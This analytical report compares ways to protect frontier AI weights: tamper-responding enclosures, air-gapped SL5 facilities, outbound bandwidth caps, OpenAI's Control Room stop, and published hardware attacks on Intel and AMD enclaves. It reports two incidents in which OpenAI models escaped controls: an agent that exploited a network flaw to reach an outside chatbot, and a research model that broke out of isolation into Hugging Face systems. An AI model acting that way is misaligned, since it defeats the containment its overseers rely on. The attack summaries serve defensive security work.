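Encrypting and authenticating the H100's memory traffic would take about 11 percent of the chip's computing capacity. The memory moves about 3 × 10^12 bytes a second, each byte requires roughly 75 operations, and the chip can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. By the same method, encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take about 3 percent. Dedicated circuits might lower both figures, but 11 percent is high given that Petrie and Aarne regard even a 1 to 2 percent increase in cost as a significant burden in typical cases.

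A tamper response can't erase a copy that has already been stolen, whether an insider copied the decrypted weights or an intruder took the key. The sensors therefore have to detect the first theft in time to stop it.

### Leaving evidence or responding

Petrie and Aarne's report is the second in a three-part series commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. It proposes "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEG. A small processor would check how an accelerator is being used, and an enclosure would protect the equipment from tampering. The main purpose is to let companies or countries prove that they are following AI rules, such as a limit on the computation in a training run, without revealing their models. Protecting weights is one of several other uses.

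Whether an enclosure needs to respond to tampering or only show it depends on whether the attacker fears being caught. A regulated company, or a state secretly breaking a treaty, has a lot to lose if an inspector finds a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is sufficient to verify how such parties have used their chips, because it would be hard to tamper with many accelerators without anyone noticing. A broken seal would not deter a state that openly abandons the treaty. To hold that state to its commitments, the hardware would have to disable the accelerator before anyone could get around the rules.

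Evidence of tampering is a poor defence for model weights because an inspector finds the damage only after the weights are gone, though it may deter thieves who want to avoid discovery.

An enclosure can be good enough for arms control but far too weak to protect weights, because the number of devices an attacker must defeat can differ greatly. Petrie and Aarne note that a state that wants to escape licensing rules might have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators, while a thief might need to compromise only one. Suppose, for illustration, that defeating each enclosure costs $1 million. Freeing 10,000 accelerators from a treaty would then cost $10 billion, which could make even a rich government hesitate. Stealing a model would cost $1 million, which is within the budget that RAND assigns to a crime syndicate.

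Evidence of tampering is still useful because the owner learns from it that a theft may have happened and that the machine can no longer be trusted. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it.

They also describe a design that combines tamper evidence with tamper response. Whenever the device needs its key, it calculates the key from tiny physical irregularities in the enclosure, which act as a physically unclonable function. Damaging the enclosure changes the irregularities, so the device can no longer produce the right key. This needs no battery. But calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop some attacks unless the device also has active sensors, and the key must still be present in the device's circuits while in use.

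Tamper response matters most for protecting weights, but Petrie and Aarne's roadmap, one of the most detailed public proposals in this area, starts with tamper evidence. They estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, and they want something deployable within one to three years. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights. An enclosure that could stop a state acting openly might become a separate project, and they suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better placed to judge whether it's feasible.

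### Erasing secrets or disabling the chip

Petrie and Aarne say the response to tampering should depend on the goal. The device should erase its data and keys if the goal is to keep data confidential, or permanently disable the accelerator if the goal is to prevent forbidden uses of it. They outline several ways to disable an accelerator, including electrical damage, an irreversible change built into the chip, and physical destruction. Some could be added to existing accelerators, while others require the manufacturer to redesign the chip.

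Permanently disabling an accelerator protects weights less than it might seem to, because a thief who has stolen a model can run it on other accelerators. Erasing the chip's signing key is enough to stop it from producing valid attestations, and the owner can also remove the chip from the list of approved machines. After that, no properly run key service will send it weights, even if the chip still works.

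Disabling the hardware would help if the erasure was incomplete. A chip might contain secrets that the designers forgot to include in the erasure, or a fault might interrupt it halfway. Destroying the chip could then protect whatever was left, provided the destruction was thorough.

### The argument for physical destruction

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at BSides Las Vegas in August 2025, proposes using commercial explosives to destroy a GPU when it detects tampering, and describes this as a stronger guarantee than zeroization. The reasoning is that an attacker with unlimited time and a working chip can image it, copy its design, modify it or extract any remaining secrets, but can do much less with fragments. The talk also suggests that manufacturers could protect chips this way from the factory onwards to prevent tampering during shipping.

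This argument is reasonable for cases where the destruction succeeds. The talk also claims that the method is reliable, but its table of results doesn't support that very well. Four of the eight trials destroyed the chip. Of the other four, one left the chip intact, one caused no destruction, one is listed as "Unclear/ineffective", and in one the explosion only dislodged the chip.

The trials compared different arrangements, and the talk claims reliable destruction only for a properly arranged device, so some failures are normal at this stage. But no arrangement appears in the table twice, so each one that worked was shown to work only once. A tester would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a device fails less than once in a hundred attempts. The "proven reliability" in the talk's summary refers to the explosives' record in industry, which is evidence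 that they go off when triggered, but not that they destroy the chip thoroughly enough.

Under Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, a storage device counts as destroyed only if nobody could recover its data with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. They warn that emergency measures such as shooting a hole through a drive may leave parts of it readable. The same worry applies to any keys stored permanently inside a processor. The talk describes the physical state of the chips afterwards but reports no attempt to recover data from them. A chip that had only come loose would fail the draft's standard.

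An owner can test zeroization on every device before putting it into service, then reload the keys. The talk doesn't address this practical advantage over explosives. Testing an explosive destroys the GPU, so confidence in the method has to come from destroying many similar GPUs.

The talk calls the method suitable for immediate deployment, but that is hard to reconcile with the work still to be done. People deliberately set off the charges in the trials, and the talk leaves two things to future work: connecting the charges to advanced tamper sensors, and certified containment that would let people handle and transport the devices without special licences. Until that containment exists, a data centre would need permits and trained staff to keep explosives inside machines that technicians regularly repair. The talk also describes destruction more modestly, as a last line of defence behind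 measures such as zeroization, which is easier to accept.

### Fitting an enclosure around an accelerator

Any sealed enclosure is hard to cool, and accelerators produce a lot of heat. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. An enclosure that sits between the chip and its cooling system has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. One that surrounds both has to let the heat out, usually through openings for air or liquid, and an attacker might get in through any of them.

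Repairs are a further difficulty, since a secure enclosure should ideally stay closed for good. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Not every interruption requires opening a machine, but repairs are routine at this scale. Sensors that are triggered by every repair are useless, but if technicians can switch them off, an attacker can pretend to be a technician or bribe one.

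The size of the enclosure makes a large difference. A bigger one doesn't have to fit a particular accelerator so closely, so it is probably quicker to design and install. But it also contains more parts that can fail. For an enclosure with n accelerators, each with a probability p of failing in a year,

probability of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have a more than 97 percent chance of at least one failure within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. Spares suit some network layouts better than others, and in the grids that Google uses for its TPUs, one failed chip complicates data routing. A large enclosure also gives an attacker access to many accelerators at once and more surface to search for a flaw.

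Petrie and Aarne list "infrequent false positives" among their 25 design goals but don't say how infrequent. Their suggestion to use many sensors that can each trigger the response independently is in tension with this goal. It prevents an attacker from defeating the system by disabling one sensor, but a fault in any sensor could set off the response when nobody is attacking. If the response is key erasure, a false alarm might mean an interruption and a new copy of the key, whereas permanent disablement means buying another accelerator.

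An enemy could also set off the tamper response on purpose. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might plant backdoors in the guarantee system to sabotage accelerators, either openly or by introducing subtle errors. Any mechanism that can disable a fleet of accelerators is an attractive target for someone who wants to stop a rival's AI programme rather than steal its weights.

Timing may be as serious an obstacle as any of these. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG deployed at scale by 2027, before the largest planned data centres filled up with ordinary chips. They estimate that if manufacturers built the necessary hardware into their accelerators, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace the old ones in frontier development. Adding enclosures to existing accelerators would be faster, but an attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from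 the chip it controls.

### Whether an enclosure can stop a state

Nobody has publicly broken the Level 4 devices that Petrie and Aarne found on sale, though researchers did break an older IBM model. This is some evidence that the best enclosures are good, but less than it seems. Secrecy is commonly part of the defence in this field, so manufacturers publish little about how the protections work, and outside researchers have less to study. A government that learned how to open one of these devices would also have strong reason not to reveal it.

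Petrie and Aarne conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, judging by the public literature, but that states can probably defeat them. They cite no known case of a state defeating one, so their conclusion about states is an informed judgement. It seems sensible given their view that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and it fits the doubts that some of RAND's experts had about stopping such attackers. Petrie and Aarne also say it is hard to estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat each additional device.

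Security can be useful without being perfect, and Petrie and Aarne propose judging it by whether defeating the system would cost most actors more than they would gain. Weights make this standard hard to meet, because a thief avoids the whole cost of training and might have to open only one enclosure. A good tamper-responding enclosure would probably still defeat a dishonest technician or a criminal group, and would force a state to spend time and specialist effort. Relying on it alone would be unwise against the most capable attackers RAND describes.

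Petrie and Aarne suggest putting one enclosure inside another, so that an attacker has trouble getting tools close to the chip. The outer enclosure could be a server tray or a rack. As an extreme example, they mention an entire data centre, where an attacker would first have to bring tools past locks and cameras.

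## The case for isolated facilities and reversible shutdown

A third approach starts with the data centre, the largest enclosure that Petrie and Aarne mention. Its supporters still want chips that attest to their software and resist tampering, but they would put them in a guarded building, on a network with no outside connections, so that an attacker who defeats a chip still has to get the weights out. They also want emergency measures that operators can undo, such as stopping a job or suspending someone's access.

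The most detailed public plan of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants frontier developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, focuses on preparations that take years, such as buildings and chip designs. A developer that had made them could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The acknowledgments name security executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, who don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

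The draft assumes the same threat as RAND's SL5, a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a developer to gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They also expect rival states to have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model. Isolation looks more practical in this case than for a public chatbot, which has to exchange data with millions of users.

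Unlike RAND's study, the draft aims to protect availability and integrity as well as confidentiality. By that standard, a fail-safe that destroyed a developer's only copy of a model would be a security failure even if no one had tried to steal it.

### A network within a network

Developers would train and run their most valuable models on what the draft calls the SL5 Network. It is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can still connect several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, through encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still get past the other.

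This network contains smaller zones called Weight Enclaves. Each is an isolated group of machines, which might fill a rack, a room or a building. "Enclave" here doesn't mean a protected region of a processor. Anything that needs direct access to the weights happens there, including training and answering questions. Researchers and AI agents elsewhere on the SL5 Network can send the model requests but can't read its weights.

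Each Weight Enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two of them directly. To move more data than the outbound limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several sites. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that the sites could exchange training updates on disks once a day.

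The buildings follow US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They have shielded walls, interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and windows only where safety codes require them. Racks that process the weights need extra shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secrets are stored in the open, or within 15 minutes if they are in approved containers.

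Those response times make it easier for the chip to protect the weights. A thief who has taken a server away can work on its enclosure for months, whereas an intruder in a guarded room has minutes. An enclosure that a state's laboratory could defeat might well withstand an attack that short. This assumes that the attacker hasn't recruited the people who answer the alarm.

### Two people and signed code

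The draft's main defence against a disloyal employee is a two-person rule. Any sensitive operation on the weights or their keys requires two people, at least one of whom must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearances. A developer can enforce the rule cryptographically by splitting a key so that neither person has all of it.

The rule extends to the buildings, where two authorized people must be present in the protected areas at all times. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a constant escort. Every place with access to the SL5 Network must be in a protected area, so most researchers would apparently need either that clearance or an escort to do their daily work. A large research team seems unlikely to accept this for long. Thiergart and colleagues also aren't sure that private background checks are good enough for the threat, and say that developers may need the government's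 help.

Two-person approval can slow an emergency response, because the second person may take time to arrive. A developer could avoid this by letting one person stop a model but requiring two to restart it. This only makes sense if the stop is reversible, since few developers would want a single employee to be able to destroy a model.

The draft is just as strict about software. A Weight Enclave blocks every program that the developer hasn't tested and signed, and engineers can't open an interactive coding session there. Faster, messier work happens in the rest of the SL5 Network, where AI-written experiments can run in confined machines without a full human review. This split makes sense because researchers who had to wait for a signature on every experiment would probably look for ways around the rule.

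### What the accelerators must do

Isolated facilities still need secure chips. Thiergart and colleagues want each accelerator in a Weight Enclave to have its own root of trust, attest to its firmware, encrypt its links to other accelerators and run only signed code. The accelerator must also block the host from accessing its memory without relying on the host's software. Tamper protection has to cover every part of the chip where data is unencrypted, including the circuits that do the arithmetic.

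NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on an enclave in the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so an attacker who breaks that enclave may gain access to the accelerator too. Commercial chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

Even with signed code, a compromised host may be able to run several small, individually approved operations in an order that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current products have no defence against it. One possible solution is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also means the owner need not trust the host's processor. Another is to merge many operations into larger programs and check each program as a whole. Developers could do that without the chipmaker's help, but it would complicate their software.

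Chipmakers must include most of these features before finalizing a design, and developing them takes years. The Task Force lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question. Even a plan in which the chip is only one layer of protection therefore depends on chipmakers to meet its 2028 or 2029 target.

Thiergart and colleagues mention zeroization briefly, writing that responses to tampering "may include zeroization of sensitive data", and leave the choice of mechanism to a risk assessment. Several of the other responses in the draft are easy to reverse. A developer can suspend an employee's access, quarantine suspicious data for a person to review, or use encryption devices that stop passing traffic when they fail. But the last measure can take a site offline, and the Task Force is still working out what backup the devices would need.

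### Limiting how fast data can leave

The draft's cap on outbound data depends much less on the accelerators. Hardware at the edge of a Weight Enclave limits how many bits can leave each second, whatever the software inside is doing. Unlike tamper response, a cap slows even a theft that nobody has noticed, and it can't raise a false alarm. However, it also constantly slows legitimate traffic.

The time a thief needs is simple to calculate:

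seconds needed = 8 × size in bytes ÷ limit in bits per second

A one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out takes about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, or about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. The table also shows times for a 256-bit key and for a tenth of the model, which is the largest effective size that RAND advises defenders to assume.

| Outbound limit | 1 terabyte | 100 gigabytes | One key |
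|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 5 years | 0.05 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days | 0.0003 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | Under a microsecond |

No practical cap can stop a key from leaving, so someone who stole one of the encrypted disks that travel between sites could still get the key and unlock it. The cap also does little to protect research secrets, which can be as short as a couple of lines of code, according to *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres (Thiergart, 2025).

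An air gap doesn't have to be perfect to protect the weights themselves, though. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* considers a different problem, in which inspectors monitor a data centre whose owner may be cheating. It finds that an air gap becomes much cheaper if the inspectors can tolerate hidden leaks of a few kilobits per second. At 5 kilobits per second, stealing even a tenth of a terabyte would take five years. The comparison is limited because MIRI's cheating owner loses if caught once, while a thief may not care about being discovered after stealing the weights.

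The right bandwidth limit depends on the size of the model and the patience of the attacker, and the Task Force hasn't settled on a number. To make the theft of 100 gigabytes take two years, a developer would have to limit the Weight Enclave to about 12.7 kilobits per second, or roughly 400 tokens of uncompressed text per second. That might be enough for a small group reading a model's conclusions, but it is very little for a company.

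A cap works only if the outputs that legitimate users need are far smaller than the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that developers need other controls if it fails. It could easily fail. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. If, for illustration, each agent wrote 50 tokens a second and all the text left the Weight Enclave, the total would be about 170 gigabytes a day. A connection fast enough for that text would let a thief take 100 gigabytes in about 14 hours.

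Developers can reduce the traffic leaving the Weight Enclave. Most of a reasoning model's output is intermediate reasoning that nobody outside needs to see, so the enclave could remove it before sending the answer. Programs that need large amounts of output could run inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest letting the protected model send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models would carry out elsewhere on the SL5 Network. These measures seem workable for internal research but would be much harder to apply to a product with millions of customers.

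### What developers have published

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* cites a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt for bandwidth caps and notes that Anthropic has since adopted such limits. Anthropic described its limits as "preliminary" in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models. The limits were among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic also required two people to authorize access to model weights, allowed only approved programs on certain machines and tightened its procedures for changing systems.

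Anthropic's ASL-3 measures and the SL5 draft both include two-person approval, approved software and outbound limits, so at least some versions of these controls are practical at a frontier developer. But Anthropic designed its measures to protect weights from non-state attackers, so they are weak evidence of how well the controls would work against the attacker the Task Force assumes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption of unreleased weights at rest and in transit, continuous monitoring, multi-party approval and detailed logs. Encryption at rest and in transit does not protect weights while they are in use. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and lists protecting weights from unauthorized people as one of the shared elements.

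These documents describe what companies intend or say they have done, and outsiders can't easily check how well the measures work. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. Her guess was informal and is now old. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practices do not reach SL5. The institute, which hosts the Task Force, expects that on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

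### Stopping a model without destroying it

OpenAI has described its emergency stop in more detail than most companies have. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers the company's safeguards from training to public release, including a central system that tracks the jobs running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a model's output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause its job.

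凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI stops a training job. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If they find a problem, they can alert staff or pause the job directly, depending on the risk. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. This can take up to 35 seconds because that software temporarily stores earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

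The stop works even if researchers haven't built one into their own programs. It also fails closed, so if Control Room crashes or someone tampers with it, the affected jobs get no more output until Control Room is working again. An attacker could exploit this to interrupt research, but the weights, keys and chips would survive. OpenAI can use such a cautious default because it can reverse the result.

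A fast shutdown helps only once a person or monitor triggers it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a flaw in network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent blocks. OpenAI probably lost a great deal of computing time, but it could resume with its models intact.

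The bandwidth cap determines how much data a thief could take during those delays. Through a 1-gigabit connection, a thief could take about 4.4 gigabytes in 35 seconds and more than a terabyte in two and a half hours. Through a 1-megabit connection, the totals would be about 4.4 megabytes and 1.1 gigabytes. With a low enough cap, people have time to investigate before they act, which weakens the argument for letting a sensor trigger immediate destruction.

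Control Room stops a model from producing output but doesn't stop someone from copying files, so it doesn't replace a cap. An intruder can read the weights from storage without querying the model. Stopping that theft would require a similar control over storage and data transfers.

Isolation is also hard to maintain, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, one of its research models got around the controls that separated it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 日本時事新聞, the model reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI has since rebuilt its research systems so that frontier training happens offline, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out.

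Even an air-gapped network needs software and training data from outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding incoming data in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, with people reviewing suspicious cases. They concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably detect malicious content that a sophisticated attacker has designed to pass screening.

### Whether isolation could stop a state

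Some security practitioners think that even full SL5 would fail. They argue that nobody can expect to keep a constantly used file from a determined state for two years. Computers have to read the file, people have to maintain the computers, and a state can use espionage techniques that RAND's list leaves out.

The same sceptics doubt that any developer would accept the necessary restrictions. In their experience, organizations that ask for the highest security often reject what it requires, then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. A developer that did accept the restrictions might fall behind one that didn't. They think it would be more useful to prepare for a world in which the weights have already leaked.

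Public evidence can't settle whether a state would succeed, since governments have good reasons to hide both successes and failures. The doubts about adoption are easier to assess, and they look well founded. Thiergart herself said in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalization common in government programmes would cut productivity too much for AI companies, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She also listed as an open question whether developers could let anyone use a model at all under SL5. The draft's escorts and windowless rooms suggest the Task Force hasn't solved this.

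Thiergart replies to the pessimists that imperfect security is still worth having. She argues that developers can make attacks much more expensive, and that containing a dangerous model for a while gives people time to find better solutions. For example, reducing the cap from 1 gigabit to 1 megabit per second gives defenders a thousand times as long to notice a theft. The field also moves so fast that a model that takes three months to steal may be out of date by the time the theft is complete.

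Nevo makes a related argument for a national programme to prepare for SL5. He expects the programme to protect AI systems from the overwhelming majority of attackers, and to give the US government and industry the option of defending against the most capable states if that becomes important. This is a good reason to begin the slow work on buildings and chips now, even for someone who doubts that SL5 is achievable.

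However, having the option to close the network is much less useful than having the protection already in place. A state that expects a developer to close its network has an incentive to steal the weights first, and six months gives it a long time to try. Closing the network after a theft would protect later models but not the weights already stolen.

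## Whether enclaves withstand a hostile operator

Attested release protects a model only if the enclave keeps out whoever runs the machine. Academic researchers have broken both kinds of server enclave that Intel sells, SGX and TDX, as well as AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

How serious an attack on an enclave is depends on the access it requires. An operator who needs only the host's software can attack many machines remotely, while one who has to open a server and attach equipment must spend time beside it, which guards and cameras can prevent. Chipmakers also make this distinction. They generally patch software attacks but don't promise to stop physical ones.

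### Attacks through the host's software

Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could read arbitrary memory inside an SGX enclave, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. It exploited one of the shortcuts that make processors fast. One example of such a shortcut, described by Gloria Z (2026) in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is speculative execution, in which a processor starts work before it knows whether it will need the result. An attacker can exploit this early work to expose protected memory. Chipmakers could patch flaws like this one, but Gloria Z notes that giving up some of the shortcuts would make processors much slower.

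Unmitigated Risk attributes enclaves' weaknesses to a mismatch between design and use. Intel built SGX for desktop computers, for tasks such as stopping a PC's owner from copying films. In a cloud, strangers' programs may share a processor with the enclave, and the operator controls everything around it. This mismatch explains a lot about SGX but less about SEV-SNP and TDX, which AMD and Intel designed more explicitly for the cloud.

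In 2023, CacheWarp became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, which is meant to stop the host from altering a virtual machine's memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers could use it to break into an encrypted virtual machine and gain higher privileges inside. Encryption doesn't help much at that point, because an attacker who controls a privileged program inside the virtual machine can read its memory in decrypted form.

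In January 2026, CISPA, the German research centre behind CacheWarp, disclosed StackWarp, an attack that affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. CISPA lists demonstrations against password checks and encryption keys, and The Hacker News reports that the researchers recovered a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD had already released updates in July and October 2025.

In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD's chips check updates to their microcode, the low-level code inside a processor. The chips should accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it, but the signature check used an insecure hash, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine running SEV-SNP. Attestation then provides very little assurance, because every measurement is reliable only if the chip behaves as its maker intended.

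*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an operator could read and write the memory of a virtual machine protected by AMD's hardware and forge its attestation reports. The attack needs no physical access and no program inside the victim's machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports a 100 percent success rate. The ETH Zurich researchers told AMD in August 2025, but customers had no way of knowing about the flaw until April 2026, when AMD published guidance and patches for three generations of processors.

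Fabricked manipulates the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD processor that carries memory traffic. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (2026) break SEV-SNP through the same component. *Mior* again gives the operator both access to protected memory and valid-looking attestations. *SKYFALL* reads data left in the processor's cache, partly by exploiting gaps in AMD's fixes for an earlier attack.

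Researchers published five software attacks on SEV-SNP within a year, and several targeted a part of the chip that AMD had recently fixed. A developer should probably assume that somebody knows of an unpatched flaw at any time. University researchers report the flaws they find to the chipmaker, but a state might not.

### Recovering the weights themselves

Most attacks on enclaves target keys, passwords or memory in general, but a few target neural networks. *HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recovered model weights from networks inside an AMD enclave by observing the encrypted memory. The recovered weights reproduce what the network does but may not match the originals exactly, which would matter little to a thief.

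*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes a similar result for SGX. An activation function is a simple operation that a network applies to each artificial neuron's output. In many popular machine-learning libraries, the pattern of memory use during this step depends on the numbers involved, and the host can observe that pattern from outside the enclave. The paper recommends checking machine-learning software for such leaks as carefully as engineers check encryption software. That seems right, though it would be a big change for a field that constantly rewrites its code to make it faster.

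Neither result shows that an operator could copy a frontier model this way, because the networks in these experiments ran on the processor, while a large model runs almost entirely on accelerators. The processor's enclave still matters because in the usual design it receives the key, decrypts the weights and passes them on. An attacker who breaks it at that moment can read the weights directly, without inferring anything from memory patterns.

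Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack that reconstructed users' prompts to a language model word for word from TDX virtual machines without breaking their encryption. The attack doesn't expose the weights, but it weakens the privacy benefit that was supposed to persuade businesses to pay for enclaves.

### Patches on a machine the attacker runs

On a rented server, a patch takes effect only once it is installed by the operator, whom the enclave is meant to keep out. The key service can refuse to release keys to machines whose attestations show old firmware, and Gloria Z recommends treating older versions as insecure as soon as a fix exists.

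SGX.Fail, a 2022 study cited by Unmitigated Risk, found that vulnerable machines still passed as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. This is probably because rejecting all vulnerable machines would cut off every machine still waiting for its update.

The wait for a complete fix can last weeks. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD listed one part of the Mior fix with a date of August 12 but planned to give server makers the remaining firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Server makers then have to pass it on to their customers. A developer that insisted on the complete fix could have gone weeks without AMD servers it was willing to use.

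Checking versions also works only if the attacker can't forge the version along with the rest of the report. Mior and Fabricked both produce false attestations, so an owner can't simply trust an unpatched machine's report.

### What attestation leaves out

An operator may be able to get around the enclave without breaking it, by using anything that affects the software but isn't part of the measurement. Feature flags, environment variables and start-up options can change what a program does without changing its hash. Gloria Z points to an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which found many weaknesses of this type.

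*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a more serious attack called BadAML, which used configuration tables that the host supplies at start-up to access a virtual machine's private memory. TDX can measure those tables when the operator configures it correctly, but the post reports that Google Cloud published no signed reference values for them. A customer could therefore verify the approved firmware and still miss a malicious table. The post's author works at Ritual, whose blockchain relies on enclaves, and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem.

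Attestation of accelerators also has a gap. On NVIDIA's B300 systems, separate software on the host manages the fast links between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer can verify the processor, each GPU's confidential mode and the general health of those links, but can't yet get evidence of which link-management software is running or how it routes data. Nobody has shown an attack through this gap, though large models depend heavily on those links.

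An attacker can also divert a customer's connection to an enclave. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarizes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects web traffic. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented diversion. A customer could therefore verify a genuine server and then encrypt data to a malicious one. The flaw affects WhatsApp's system and Contrast, a product of Edgeless Systems.

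This doesn't prove that an attacker could divert a model's decryption key, since the researchers studied customers' connections and not every key service works the same way. But attestation gives better evidence of what software is running than of where the machine is, and that is a problem for both customers' connections and key delivery.

### Attacks that need the machine itself

Physical attacks on server memory used to look expensive. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, according to *TEE.fail*, a paper by Chuang, Seto and colleagues. They carried out such an attack for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. Most of these attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

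| Attack | Products | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Chipmakers' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | About $10 | Access to protected memory | Fixes |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; a tampered AMD virtual machine that passed attestation | Out of scope |
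| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Physical, for under 45 minutes | Under $1,000 | A key that signs SGX attestations | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from a program in an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope; no fix planned |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Brief physical access, plus control of the server's software | Under $200 | Interference with protected virtual machines; forged TDX attestations | Coordinated disclosure with the researchers |

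BadRAM broke AMD's protections with $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel and AMD responded with software updates. Many of the same researchers then built Battering RAM, which gets past those updates. KU Leuven, where much of the team works, says the weakness is in the hardware architecture and has no easy fix. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares Battering RAM with WireTap, which Georgia Tech and Purdue University published at about the same time.

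Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. A few weeks later, TEE.fail broke machines with DDR5, which newer servers use, but it needed bulky laboratory equipment that slowed the memory down, which somebody might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a compact board that runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The board costs under $200, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

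All of these devices cost no more than the $1,000 that RAND allots to an amateur's entire operation. The price of the equipment is therefore no longer a barrier, though an attacker still needs the skill to use it and access to the building.

### Why encrypted memory still leaks

Server enclaves encrypt their memory deterministically. The encrypted form of some data depends only on the key, the data and the address where the processor stores them:

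ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

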